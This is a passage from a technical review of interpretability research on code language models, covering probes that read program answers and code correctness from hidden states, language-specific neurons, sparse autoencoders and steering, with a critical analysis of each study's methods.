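Chen and colleagues moved hidden states from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B into the prompt `# The value of x is "` and let the model pick any token, without subtracting anything. States from two to eight layers before the usable layer gave the right answer 3 to 18 per cent of the time, depending on the family and the layer. States from the usable layer itself gave it 20 to 44 per cent of the time.

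Chen and colleagues argue that this rise doesn't follow from their definition, because the prompt is different. But the prompt differs from the original comment only in the variable's name, and the usable layer is the first one where both tests succeeded, so some rise was almost guaranteed. The later layers are better evidence, because the rate rose further there in all six families. It should have dropped again if the first success had usually been luck.

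"Usable" is a weak criterion because it only requires the hidden state to raise the right digit's score more than any other digit's, relative to the comment line alone. The model might still output something else. In every family, it failed to produce the right answer from the usable layer more than half the time.

For overprocessed runs, the researchers mixed 30 per cent of the hidden state from the usable layer into the hidden state two layers later. This corrected 47.8 per cent of the wrong outputs on average, but the same treatment left only 60 to 96 per cent of resolved runs correct, depending on the family. Mixing in a hidden state from an unrelated program would show how many of the corrections came merely from disturbing the hidden state.

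Mixing the hidden state from the first readable layer into a layer near the end corrected 22 to 38 per cent of wrong outputs in unresolved runs, while 84 to 100 per cent of resolved runs stayed correct. Some unresolved runs therefore seem to contain information that could have helped, although most stayed wrong.

### Why unrolled loops are harder

In a 2025 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, unrolling a loop lowered models' accuracy more than any other rewrite, even though it doesn't change the loop's result. Chen and colleagues cite this study as their motivation.

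In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became usable for 66.6 per cent of loops but only 54.7 per cent of unrolled loops. Once it was usable, the model's output was correct at similar rates for the two forms, 53 and 51 per cent. Across all the models, the probe first succeeded at similar average depths, 12 and 16 per cent of the way through the layers. These figures support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the difference arises mainly between the answer becoming readable and becoming usable.

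The loop itself may not be the cause, though. In the study's published example, as in the pair above, the loop version receives its starting values in the function call, just before the comment, while the unrolled version sets them at the top of the function, further from the answer. Testing an unrolled program that receives its starting values in the call would show whether their position matters.

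Chen and colleagues traced part of the difference to late feed-forward blocks, using 107 matched pairs of programs that update two variables at once. They copied the block outputs in layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run. This closed 82.6 per cent of the gap in the right answer's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong outputs. Copying attention outputs, or a block's output from an unrelated program, corrected none.

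However, those controls covered only layer 26. Copying only that layer's block from the matching loop closed 59.8 per cent of the gap and corrected one output, while copying it from the unrelated program closed 29.5 per cent and corrected none. The copied output may also just carry the answer the loop run had already found. The experiment therefore helps to show where the model writes the answer, but not why unrolled code makes the answer harder to reach.

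### What removing the code does to the test

In a normal run, later layers can still attend to the program. Context-stripped decoding removes that access, so a decoding failure doesn't prove that the model couldn't have used the hidden state in its original setting.

Chen and colleagues checked whether moving the hidden state did harm beyond that of losing access to the code. They left it in the original prompt and blocked the comment's tokens from attending to the code after a chosen layer. Accuracy varied with depth in nearly the same way as under context-stripped decoding (a correlation of 0.978), which suggests that the move itself does little harm on average. But the check also cuts off access to the code, and two accuracy curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly even if the two methods give different results for many individual programs.

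The subtraction in step 5 is a bigger problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the right output for 1,460 of the 8,255 programs whose answer never became usable. For most of these, the probe detected the answer at some layer, but context-stripped decoding gave the right answer at the last layer for only 28.4 per cent of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the model's correct outputs depended on the code that context-stripped decoding leaves out.

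That cannot explain a failure at the last layer. No attention remains after it, so the logits before the subtraction must be the same as in the original run. Either the subtraction or the way the method groups all non-digit tokens must have changed the answer. For example, if the comment line strongly favours 1, subtracting its logits can turn a correct 1 into a different digit.

Without the subtraction, answers in all 16 models still became readable before they became usable, but the shares of the four outcomes changed. The order is therefore a more robust finding than the shares.

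### Answers that arrive from other tokens

"Brewing" suggests that the answer matures inside the last token's hidden state. It might instead arrive late from other tokens.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs and traced how it found a variable's value. To answer a query about `w` after `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, the model has to follow the chain back to 2. The researchers ran a copy of each program with a different starting number and patched the internal values from that run into the original, one location at a time. In programs that simple shortcuts couldn't solve, the number usually moved along the chain through attention heads in layers 6 to 9. Heads in layer 11 then moved it to the last token, so examining only that token would miss most of the computation.

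Larger models show a similar movement. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they predicted the output of short Python programs. Each program had a version in which a comment or name contradicted the code. Patching had the most effect at the changed word or code in early layers, at a few later tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. The information that moved may have been the choice between the comment and the code, rather than a computed answer.

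One remedy is to patch the hidden states of more than one token at once. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) patches all the tokens up to a chosen point, which also captures information that hasn't yet reached the last token.

### Beyond single digits

A single-digit answer is one token, but most programs return something longer. Chen and colleagues tested two-digit answers on 200 programs and found the gap for the first digit, and also for the second when the first was right. A wrong first digit disturbed what followed. A model that writes a long answer may therefore repeat the process for each token, with its own earlier tokens as input.

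The test on CRUXEval-O, whose answers can be lists or strings, measured only accuracy, so it provides no evidence about layers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 50.5 per cent of 200 problems, and the 14B version solved 54.0 per cent. The 0.5B version solved 1.0 per cent, largely because it kept copying a placeholder from the prompt. The models ranked roughly as they did on the short programs. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed hidden states on CRUXEval-O, but each model made only 7 to 12 errors, too few to tell whether probes could recover the correct answer when a model got it wrong.

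Other researchers have probed models that are writing code instead of predicting its output. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) trained probes to read a program's intermediate states while a model generated the program. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) applied probes to 22,714 runs in which agents edited real software. The probes predicted whether the code would pass its tests, and worked best in the middle layers. The probes also predicted properties of the program better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the model was anticipating its own edits.

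The probes may seem to predict further ahead than they can because the program rarely changes. A typical run had 52 steps but only two edits, and the program keeps the same label between edits, so the program 25 steps later is often the one the agent already has. Testing only the cases in which an edit changes the label would show how far ahead the probes can predict.

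## Hidden-state signals of correct and secure code

Some researchers train probes to predict a program's answer, which is a single digit. Others have looked for a more general signal, a direction in hidden-state space along which correct programs lie further than incorrect ones, whatever the task. Developers could use such a direction to choose among several generated programs without running them. In this research, "correct" nearly always means that a program passes the benchmark's tests.

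### From pairs of programs to a direction

Researchers start with pairs of programs for the same task, one that passes its tests and one that fails. They give the model the task and each program in turn, and save a hidden state at the last token or an average over the program's tokens. Two methods can then produce a direction *v* for each layer. One subtracts the average hidden state of the failing programs from that of the passing ones. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most:

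```
difference of means:  v = average h(passing) − average h(failing)
PCA:                  v = first principal component of the differences
                          h(passing) − h(failing), after subtracting their average

score of program x  = ± h(x) · v / ‖v‖
```

The score is the program's projection onto the direction. PCA doesn't determine the direction's sign, so researchers choose the sign that gives most passing programs the higher score.

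In this invented example, hidden states have only two entries. The first is higher for passing programs, and the second rises with the program's length:

| Task | Passing program | Failing program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 7) | (2, −5) |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (2, 6) | (2, −2) |
| 3 | (3, 6) | (1, 5) | (2, 1) |

The ideal direction is (1, 0), which ignores length. The difference of means is (2, −2), because the passing programs also happen to be shorter on average. For PCA, subtracting that average from each difference leaves (0, −3), (0, 0) and (0, 3). These vary only in length, so PCA returns the length axis, with shorter programs scoring higher. Four new programs would score as follows:

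| New program | Hidden state | Difference of means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes, medium length | (3, 5) | −1.4 | −5 |
| fails, medium length | (1, 5) | −2.8 | −5 |
| passes, long | (3, 7) | −2.8 | −7 |
| fails, short | (1, 3) | −1.4 | −3 |

The difference of means ranks the two medium-length programs correctly, while PCA does not distinguish between them. Both methods rank the short failing program above the long passing one.

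PCA does badly here partly because subtracting the average difference removes whatever all the pairs share, including the gap in correctness. Counting every pair in both orders avoids this, since the average difference is then zero. But the direction PCA finds becomes (0.45, −0.89), which still mostly reflects length, because the programs in each pair differ more in length than in correctness.

### Better than the model's own confidence?

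Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested PCA directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to pick the correct program, the benchmark's reference solution, over three failed attempts by other language models. The tasks came from HumanEval and from BigCodeBench, a harder set of practical Python tasks that use external libraries.

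They compared the direction with two measures of the model's confidence: the average log-probability it gave to the program's tokens, and the confidence it stated when asked about the program. The table shows the percentage of the time each method picked the correct program. For stated confidence, it gives the result from the better of two ways of asking. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

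| Model | BigCodeBench: probability | stated | direction | HumanEval: probability | stated | direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 |
| OpenCoder | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The direction scored highest in every row, but probability scored only 5 or 6 per cent on BigCodeBench. This is far below guessing, so the models nearly always assigned a higher probability to a failed attempt than to the reference solution. Style is a likely reason, since language models wrote all the failed attempts and the reference solutions came from elsewhere. A direction fitted on such pairs could therefore learn to recognise where a program came from instead of whether it works.

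Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also had each model rank ten of its own programs per task, which removes that clue. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on that benchmark put a correct program first for 0.8 to 6.8 per cent of tasks, slightly less often than random choice for all four models. Each gap is only three to eight tasks and may be due to chance, but the large advantage was gone. On HumanEval, the direction did better than random choice for two models, the same for CodeLlama and 13 percentage points worse for OpenCoder.

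### Trying 576 configurations

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, checked how much such results depend on the way researchers build the direction. They used the same four models and varied everything else:

- the method (difference of means or PCA)
- the hidden state (last token or average over the program)
- the wording of the prompt, with three options for fitting the direction and two for testing it
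- the source of the pairs (the benchmark itself, a set of beginner-level problems called MBPP+, or simple tasks and solutions written by a language model)
- the benchmark used for testing (HumanEval or BigCodeBench).

With four models, that makes 576 configurations. Separate validation tasks determined which layer to use in each.

No configuration was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, the best one for all four models used the difference of means, hidden states averaged over the program, and a neutral prompt containing only the task and the code. It picked the correct program 71 to 77 per cent of the time when fitted on other BigCodeBench tasks, but only 36 per cent for Mistral and 41 per cent for CodeLlama and OpenCoder when fitted on MBPP+. When fitted on the synthetic pairs, it scored 16 to 28 per cent, which is near or below chance.

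This order fits the suspicion about style. Each BigCodeBench and MBPP+ pair contains a reference solution and a language model's attempt, whereas a language model wrote both programs in the synthetic pairs. The synthetic tasks were much simpler, though, which could also explain the drop.

The best settings for one benchmark could be poor for the other. With the difference of means and a neutral prompt, averaging hidden states over the program did better than using only the last token on BigCodeBench (71 to 77 per cent against 48 to 54), but worse on HumanEval (50 to 64 per cent against 65 to 75).

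Ribeiro and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in accuracy came from each choice and each combination of choices. For directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark, the benchmark and its interactions with other choices accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation, but the benchmark alone accounted for less than 1 per cent. Average accuracy was therefore similar on the two benchmarks, but different settings produced high accuracy on each. When they included the other sources of pairs, the source alone explained 75 per cent of the variation on BigCodeBench and 18 per cent on HumanEval.

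The only preference that held on both benchmarks was for the difference of means, which generally beat PCA. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same tradeoff as in the toy example. PCA can lose the correctness signal when something else varies more, while the difference of means dilutes it with everything else that separates the two groups.

### Pairs that differ only in the bug

If style and length contaminate the direction, pairs without those differences should give a cleaner one. Ribeiro and colleagues made such pairs by putting one small bug into each reference solution, for instance by changing `==` to `!=`, and keeping the versions that failed the tests. They then fitted directions by the difference of means. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

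| Benchmark | Bug-only pairs, tested on new bug-only pairs | Bug-only pairs, tested on four candidates | Ordinary pairs, tested on four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| BigCodeBench | 83.3 | 19.6 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.6 | 47.6 | 52.8 |

The new directions distinguished programs from their damaged copies well, but on BigCodeBench they picked the correct candidate only 19.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own tasks raised this to 32.9 per cent, so a poor choice of layer explains part of the low score. Adding rewritten versions of the buggy programs, with different names and structure but the same failure, made almost no difference.

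Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a damaged copy and judging an independent attempt are different abilities. The bug-only directions may instead track how natural code looks, since random edits often produce odd code. On BigCodeBench, the models assigned higher probability to the failed attempts than to the reference solutions, so a direction for natural-looking code would tend to pick the failed attempt. Under this explanation, much of the 56.7 per cent from ordinary pairs would come from style differences that have little to do with correctness.

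### Reading the problem instead of the program

Using passing and failing programs by the same model removes the difference in authorship. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) did this in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, sampling ten programs per problem from each of Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They found that problem difficulty is another confound.

Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen passing program scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A probe that recognises only which problem is easy gives all ten attempts at a problem the same score. Its AUC is 0.90 over all 20 programs, but 0.5 when comparing attempts at the same problem.

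Campos and colleagues therefore reported both figures. They trained linear probes on hidden states from three places and tested them on new problems in the same programming language:

| Hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After asking whether the program is correct | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
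| Last token of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Last token of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe did as well before the model wrote any code as afterwards, so nearly all of its success came from recognising which problems the model tends to solve. In gpt-oss, the hidden states also held substantial information about the individual program. But when Campos and colleagues trained a probe on one programming language and tested it on another, its score fell from 0.781 to 0.623. They also didn't control for clues such as program length, which could be part of the signal that distinguishes programs written for the same problem.

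The advantage over the model's confidence, measured here as the probability that it answered "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct, also shrank. After a change of language, a PCA direction scored 0.799 in Qwen3-Coder, against 0.755 for confidence, but in gpt-oss it scored 0.666, below the 0.691 for confidence. For programs written for the same problem, no method exceeded 0.64 in either model.

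Transfer between benchmarks looked better. Signals fitted on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, scored 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder, almost the same as signals fitted on BigCodeBench itself. But a probe that mainly detects problem difficulty can transfer well and be useless for choosing between two attempts at one problem. Such a probe could still help a developer decide which problems need more testing.

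Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. In Qwen3-Coder, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the language changed. By swapping parts of hidden states between runs, they found six directions that controlled the verdict. The score of a probe limited to these directions fell only to 0.73. The limited probe had no significant advantage over the ordinary one in gpt-oss, and none of the methods transferred reliably between benchmarks.

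Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used only the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve each of 444 LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt. The probe's AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and removing its linear effect from every entry of the hidden state lowered the probe's AUC only to 0.842, so length explains little of the result. Problem difficulty may explain most of it, because the set mixes easy, medium and hard problems. Testing the probe within each level would help to check this.

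### Predicting insecure code from the prompt

Code can work and still be insecure. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, studied prompts for which tiny changes affected the security of the generated code. In one example, a stray letter in the word "otherwise" led DeepSeek-Coder to omit a check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder.

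One study made 18 changes to each token of every prompt, from single-letter typos to replacing the whole token, and tested the resulting programs for both function and security. The experiment covered five programming languages and three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. For each task where at least 10 per cent of the changes altered the result, the researchers trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the program would be both functional and secure.

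The average AUC was about 0.70, but it varied with the kind of flaw:

| Input-handling flaws | AUC | Unsafe defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 0.857 | Weak use of AES encryption | 0.761 |
| Command injection | 0.830 | File permissions | 0.728 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | Signature verification | 0.588 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak DSA keys | 0.584 |
| **Average of nine flaws** | **0.753** | **Average of nine flaws** | **0.674** |

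Preventing an input-handling flaw usually takes an extra check or conversion before the program uses outside data, while fixing an unsafe default often means changing a single value, such as a key size. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that models determine a function's overall structure before they start generating it, but determine individual values only when they reach them. This is consistent with the exceptions, since secure use of AES takes several statements and preventing XPath injection takes only a local change. They propose testing this with probes that read hidden states while the model generates the code.

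The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the researchers sorted the flaws by hand and present the groups as a description of where the high and low scores fell. If they chose the groups after seeing the scores, the p-value overstates the evidence.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain these results, because each probe covers only one task. But the probe might be detecting which word the typo damaged. The researchers split the altered prompts at random, so changes to the same word could appear in both training and test data. Testing on changes to words left unaltered in the training data would rule this out. The probes also don't isolate security, since programs that were broken but not insecure also counted as failures. Probes for functional correctness alone did about as well.

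### Probes on coding agents

Silva and colleagues, whose probes seemed to anticipate an agent's edits, worked with whole software projects. They ran agents based on two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, which contain real software problems. After each edit they checked four properties of the program:

| Property | Probe results (AUC) |
|---|---|
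| It passes all the benchmark's tests | up to 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | up to 0.84 |
| It fails a test that it passed at the start | up to 0.75 in Laguna-XS.2 |
| It parses or compiles | up to 0.78 on Pro, below 0.60 on Verified |

The last property was hard to predict on Verified because more than 92 per cent of the labels were positive, leaving few failures to learn from.

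As a check, Silva and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to 0.50. This makes errors in the procedure less likely, but it doesn't show that the probes detect program properties. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including difficulty, so the AUC of a probe that detected only difficulty would also fall to 0.50.

Simpler clues could produce high scores. Before the first edit, the agent cannot have improved or broken the program, which doesn't yet solve the task. A probe could do well on the first three properties by recognising whether the agent has started editing. Agents also run tests as they work, so the results may be in the text that the model processes. Comparing only steps after the first edit and before any test run would remove both clues.

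Probes trained on one benchmark still worked on the other, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.78 for the first two properties, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the original benchmark. This rules out clues specific to one benchmark, but not clues that occur in both, such as test results.

In the look-ahead experiment with Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for predicting whether the current program passes all the tests was about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro. It dropped to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later, and to 0.52 and 0.60 after 50 steps. The remaining signal at 50 steps may again reflect task difficulty, because a program for a hard task is likely to be failing at any point in the run.

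### Finding the faulty line

Klassert's (2026) master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used hidden states to predict which lines of a program were faulty. The labels came from comparing wrong programs with automatically repaired versions.

For whole programs, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench. Predicting faulty lines was much harder when the data mixed correct and incorrect programs. When the program was known to be wrong, the three highest-ranked lines included a faulty one 81 per cent of the time in the best setting. How far that exceeds chance depends on how long the programs are and how many of their lines are faulty. If three of 20 lines are faulty, for example, three random picks will include at least one 40 per cent of the time.

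The probe may partly detect the kinds of line that often need repair, such as complicated conditions, whether or not they contain a mistake. The labels also depend on which repair was chosen, since changing different lines can fix the same bug. Klassert suggests using the probes in two stages, first to find programs that are likely to be wrong and then to choose which lines to inspect.

### Can the signal improve the code?

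If a model uses a correctness direction when it writes code, steering it along that direction might produce better programs. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried this with diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence instead of adding one token at a time.

Probes distinguished passing from failing attempts in all six models, but did not consistently outperform the models' confidence. Tests with small changes to a program's meaning suggested that the probes detected more than surface style. Steering the models towards correctness did not reliably improve their code, although steering them the opposite way made it worse. That harm alone is weak evidence that the models use the steering direction, since steering in a random direction can also make code worse.

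## Neurons, sparse features and circuits

A correctness direction spans the whole hidden state, so it doesn't show which parts of the network matter. Other researchers have studied smaller units, such as single neurons, learned features and attention heads. Many also switched these units off or strengthened them to see how the generated code changed.

### Neurons that predict a kind of token

In *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) counted every entry of a hidden state as a neuron. Each of their seven small models had 9,984 neurons, with 768 in the initial vectors and 768 in each of 12 layers. They trained a linear probe on all the neurons to classify Java tokens by kind, then ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights.

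The probe for CodeBERT reached 0.99 accuracy on the full dataset, but it also reached 0.77 on a control task, so it could have memorised many of the tokens. The researchers then removed tokens that can have only one label, such as `=`, and kept six ambiguous kinds. Accuracy fell to 0.86 and control accuracy to 0.15, so selectivity, the difference between the two, rose from 0.22 to 0.71.

A probe limited to 299 of CodeBERT's 9,984 neurons was slightly more accurate than one that used them all (90.1 per cent against 88.6). Sharma and colleagues conclude that over 95 per cent of neurons are redundant for their four tasks. This is true of the probe, but they removed the neurons only from the probe's input, and the model may need those neurons to compute the 299. The result also means little for code search, a task with two possible answers. Probes with all the neurons were right only 47 to 54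 per cent of the time on that task, little better than guessing, so removing neurons could hardly lower their accuracy.

Some neurons looked easy to interpret. One in a Python model responded most strongly to `79`, `104`, `78`, `118` and `99`, and the researchers call it a "number neuron". Others responded to more than one kind of token. A CodeBERT neuron had positive values for numbers and negative values for identifiers, and another responded to text strings but also to a bracket.

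### Neurons for one programming language

In larger models, "neuron" usually means an entry of the longer vector inside a feed-forward block. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for such neurons that specialise in one of 11 programming languages or English. They used a measure called LAPE, originally built for human languages, which records how often a neuron is active (above zero) in each language *z*:

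```
p(z)    = share of the time the neuron is active on text in language z
p'(z)   = p(z) / sum of p over all languages
entropy = − Σ p'(z) · log p'(z)
```

Low entropy means the activity is concentrated in few languages. If a neuron is active 60 per cent of the time on Python and 6 per cent on each of Java and Go, the normalised shares are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and the entropy is 0.57. A neuron that is active 60 per cent of the time on all three has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages.

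Kargaran and colleagues switched off about 400 neurons selected for each language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually hurt the chosen language more than the others. The gap was smaller for Java and C#, whose programs had hidden states close to those of equivalent programs in other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, the method found clearly effective neurons only for English. They suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because so much of its training was on code. In both models, most of the selected neurons were in the first five layers, but those exclusive to one programming language were mainly in the last three.

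Yin and colleagues got less consistent results when they used LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on writing programs. Switching off its "Python neurons" lowered the share of Python problems solved by 8 per cent, but lowered the share of JavaScript problems by 36 per cent. Activity alone doesn't show whether a neuron affects the output, so they added the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error:

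```
PLS(neuron, language) = average over programs of |activation| × |gradient of the loss|
```

The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's value were zero. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other language, and the researchers keep the top-scoring 1 per cent. They then set these neurons to zero, or the same number of random ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within three attempts:

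| Language | Llama, intact | Without its neurons | Without random neurons | Qwen 32B, intact | Without its neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| Java | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| Python | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| Go | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 |

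Removing the selected neurons did more damage than removing random ones in every row. The clearest case is Go in Llama, where removing 315 neurons, 0.023 per cent of the total, left the model almost unable to write Go but hardly affected Python or Java. The result for Python in Qwen is much less clear, because removing random neurons did two thirds as much damage as removing the selected ones. Some of the selected neurons also matter for other languages, since removing Llama's Python neurons cut its JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent.

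Another set of neurons scored highly in all five languages, and neither model could solve any problems without them. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that these neurons encode universal programming constructs. But removing the same number of random neurons cut the scores by 49 to 77 per cent, and a model that could no longer write any coherent text would also score zero. Testing the damaged models on ordinary English would help distinguish these explanations.

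The researchers also used the neurons to guide further training, updating only the parts of Llama that contain neurons for the target language. After training on Python, the model solved 46 per cent of Python problems, compared with 42 per cent for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA did better on JavaScript, with 52 per cent against 44. All the scores are even percentages, which suggests about 50 problems per language, so the lead on Python may be only two problems. The guided method preserved performance in other languages better, with an average loss of 2.6 per cent against 7.0 for LoRA.

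### Concept layers

Yin and colleagues call some middle layers "concept layers" because syntax was hardest to read there and equivalent programs had similar hidden states. These are layers 8 to 15 of 32 in Llama and layers 31 to 43 of 64 in Qwen.

Similarity alone is weak evidence, because unrelated programs may have similar hidden states. A better test is clone detection, which means identifying pairs of programs that do the same thing. The researchers averaged each program's hidden states and called two programs clones if their averages were similar enough. This worked best inside the concept layers, with an F1 of 0.823 at layer 9 of Llama and about 0.86 at layer 38 of Qwen. Asking the models directly whether two programs were equivalent gave an F1 of 0.684 for Llama and 0.768 for Qwen. This comparison is biased towards the hidden states, because the researchers tuned the similarity threshold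 on labelled examples. The comparison between layers avoids this bias and supports the idea that middle layers hold the most useful information about a program's function.

### Neurons for recognising malicious code

In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for feed-forward neurons that help or hinder malware detection in three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless Python packages. Strengthening the helpful neurons and suppressing the ones that hinder detection could raise accuracy, while doing the reverse pushed the models towards giving the same answer for every package. The size and consistency of the effects depended heavily on the model.

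The collapse to one answer may have a simpler explanation, which is that the neurons make the model more likely to output "malicious" regardless of the code. Making the same change to the neurons while asking an unrelated yes-or-no question would show whether they are specific to malware or only affect the choice of answer.

### Why one neuron serves several concepts

A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries but represents three concepts, using directions spaced evenly around a circle:

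| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| loop | (1, 0) |
| text string | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| number | (−0.5, −0.87) |

All three concepts change the first entry, so a researcher who examined only that entry would find a neuron that responds to loops, strings and numbers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate concepts. It expands the hidden state *x* into a much longer list of feature values *a*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs of this form:

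```
a      = JumpReLU( x · W_enc + b_enc )
SAE(x) = a · W_dec + b_dec
loss   = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a)
```

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each row of *W_dec* is one feature's direction.

In the example, a loop of strength 2 gives the hidden state (2, 0). The encoder multiplies this by the three directions and gets 2, −1 and −1. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only the loop feature, and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). But if a loop and a string are both present at strength 2, the hidden state is (1, 1.73) and the encoder gets 1, 1 and −2. The right two features are active, but at half their true strength, because their directions partly cancel. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts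 are present at once, and an SAE's reconstruction usually contains some error.

The loss function doesn't guarantee that a feature matches a concept people would recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes how one concept can split across several features, or a specialised feature can take over part of a broader one. A "loop" feature might then not activate on some loops, so its inactivity wouldn't prove that the model had missed them. The survey also reports that some interpretability measures gave similar scores to SAEs trained on real models and SAEs trained on models with random parameters.

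### An error detector that flags almost everything

Tahimic and Cheng searched for features of correct and incorrect code in the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2b. They used the Python problems in MBPP and SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and the line `# Solution:`. They read the features at the last token of the prompt and chose as predictors the ones whose average strength differed most clearly between problems the model then solved and problems it failed.

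The feature for predicting failure had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, which gives an F1 of 0.821. The feature for predicting success had an F1 of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness, and they propose using the failure feature as an alarm for developers.

These scores need to be compared with how often the model fails. It solved 29.9 per cent of the problems, so 70.1 per cent of its programs were wrong. An alarm that always answered "incorrect" would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1:

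```
F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1)
   = 0.824
```

That is slightly better than the feature's 0.821. If the test programs failed at the overall rate, the feature flagged about 98 per cent of all programs, and about the same share of the correct ones. The feature carries some information (its AUC is about 0.6), but the alarm as tested is useless.

The supposed asymmetry between the two features also disappears. Always answering "correct" would give an F1 of 0.460, so the success feature's 0.504 is the better result relative to its baseline, and both features have an AUC of about 0.6. Tahimic and Cheng found that the alarm's F1 rose to 0.986 when they made the model's output more random. Always answering "incorrect" would give the same F1 if 97 per cent of the programs failed, which is plausible for very random output.

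The features can't be detecting anomalies in the code either, because at the last token of the prompt the model hasn't written any code yet. They more likely reflect how hard the problem is, like the probes that Campos and colleagues trained on prompts.

### Steering with a correctness feature

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose a different feature, one that was active 22 percentage points more often before successes than before failures. They added its direction *d* to the hidden states in layer 16, with a strength of 29 that they had picked to fix as many programs as possible:

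```
x_steered = x + 29 × d
```

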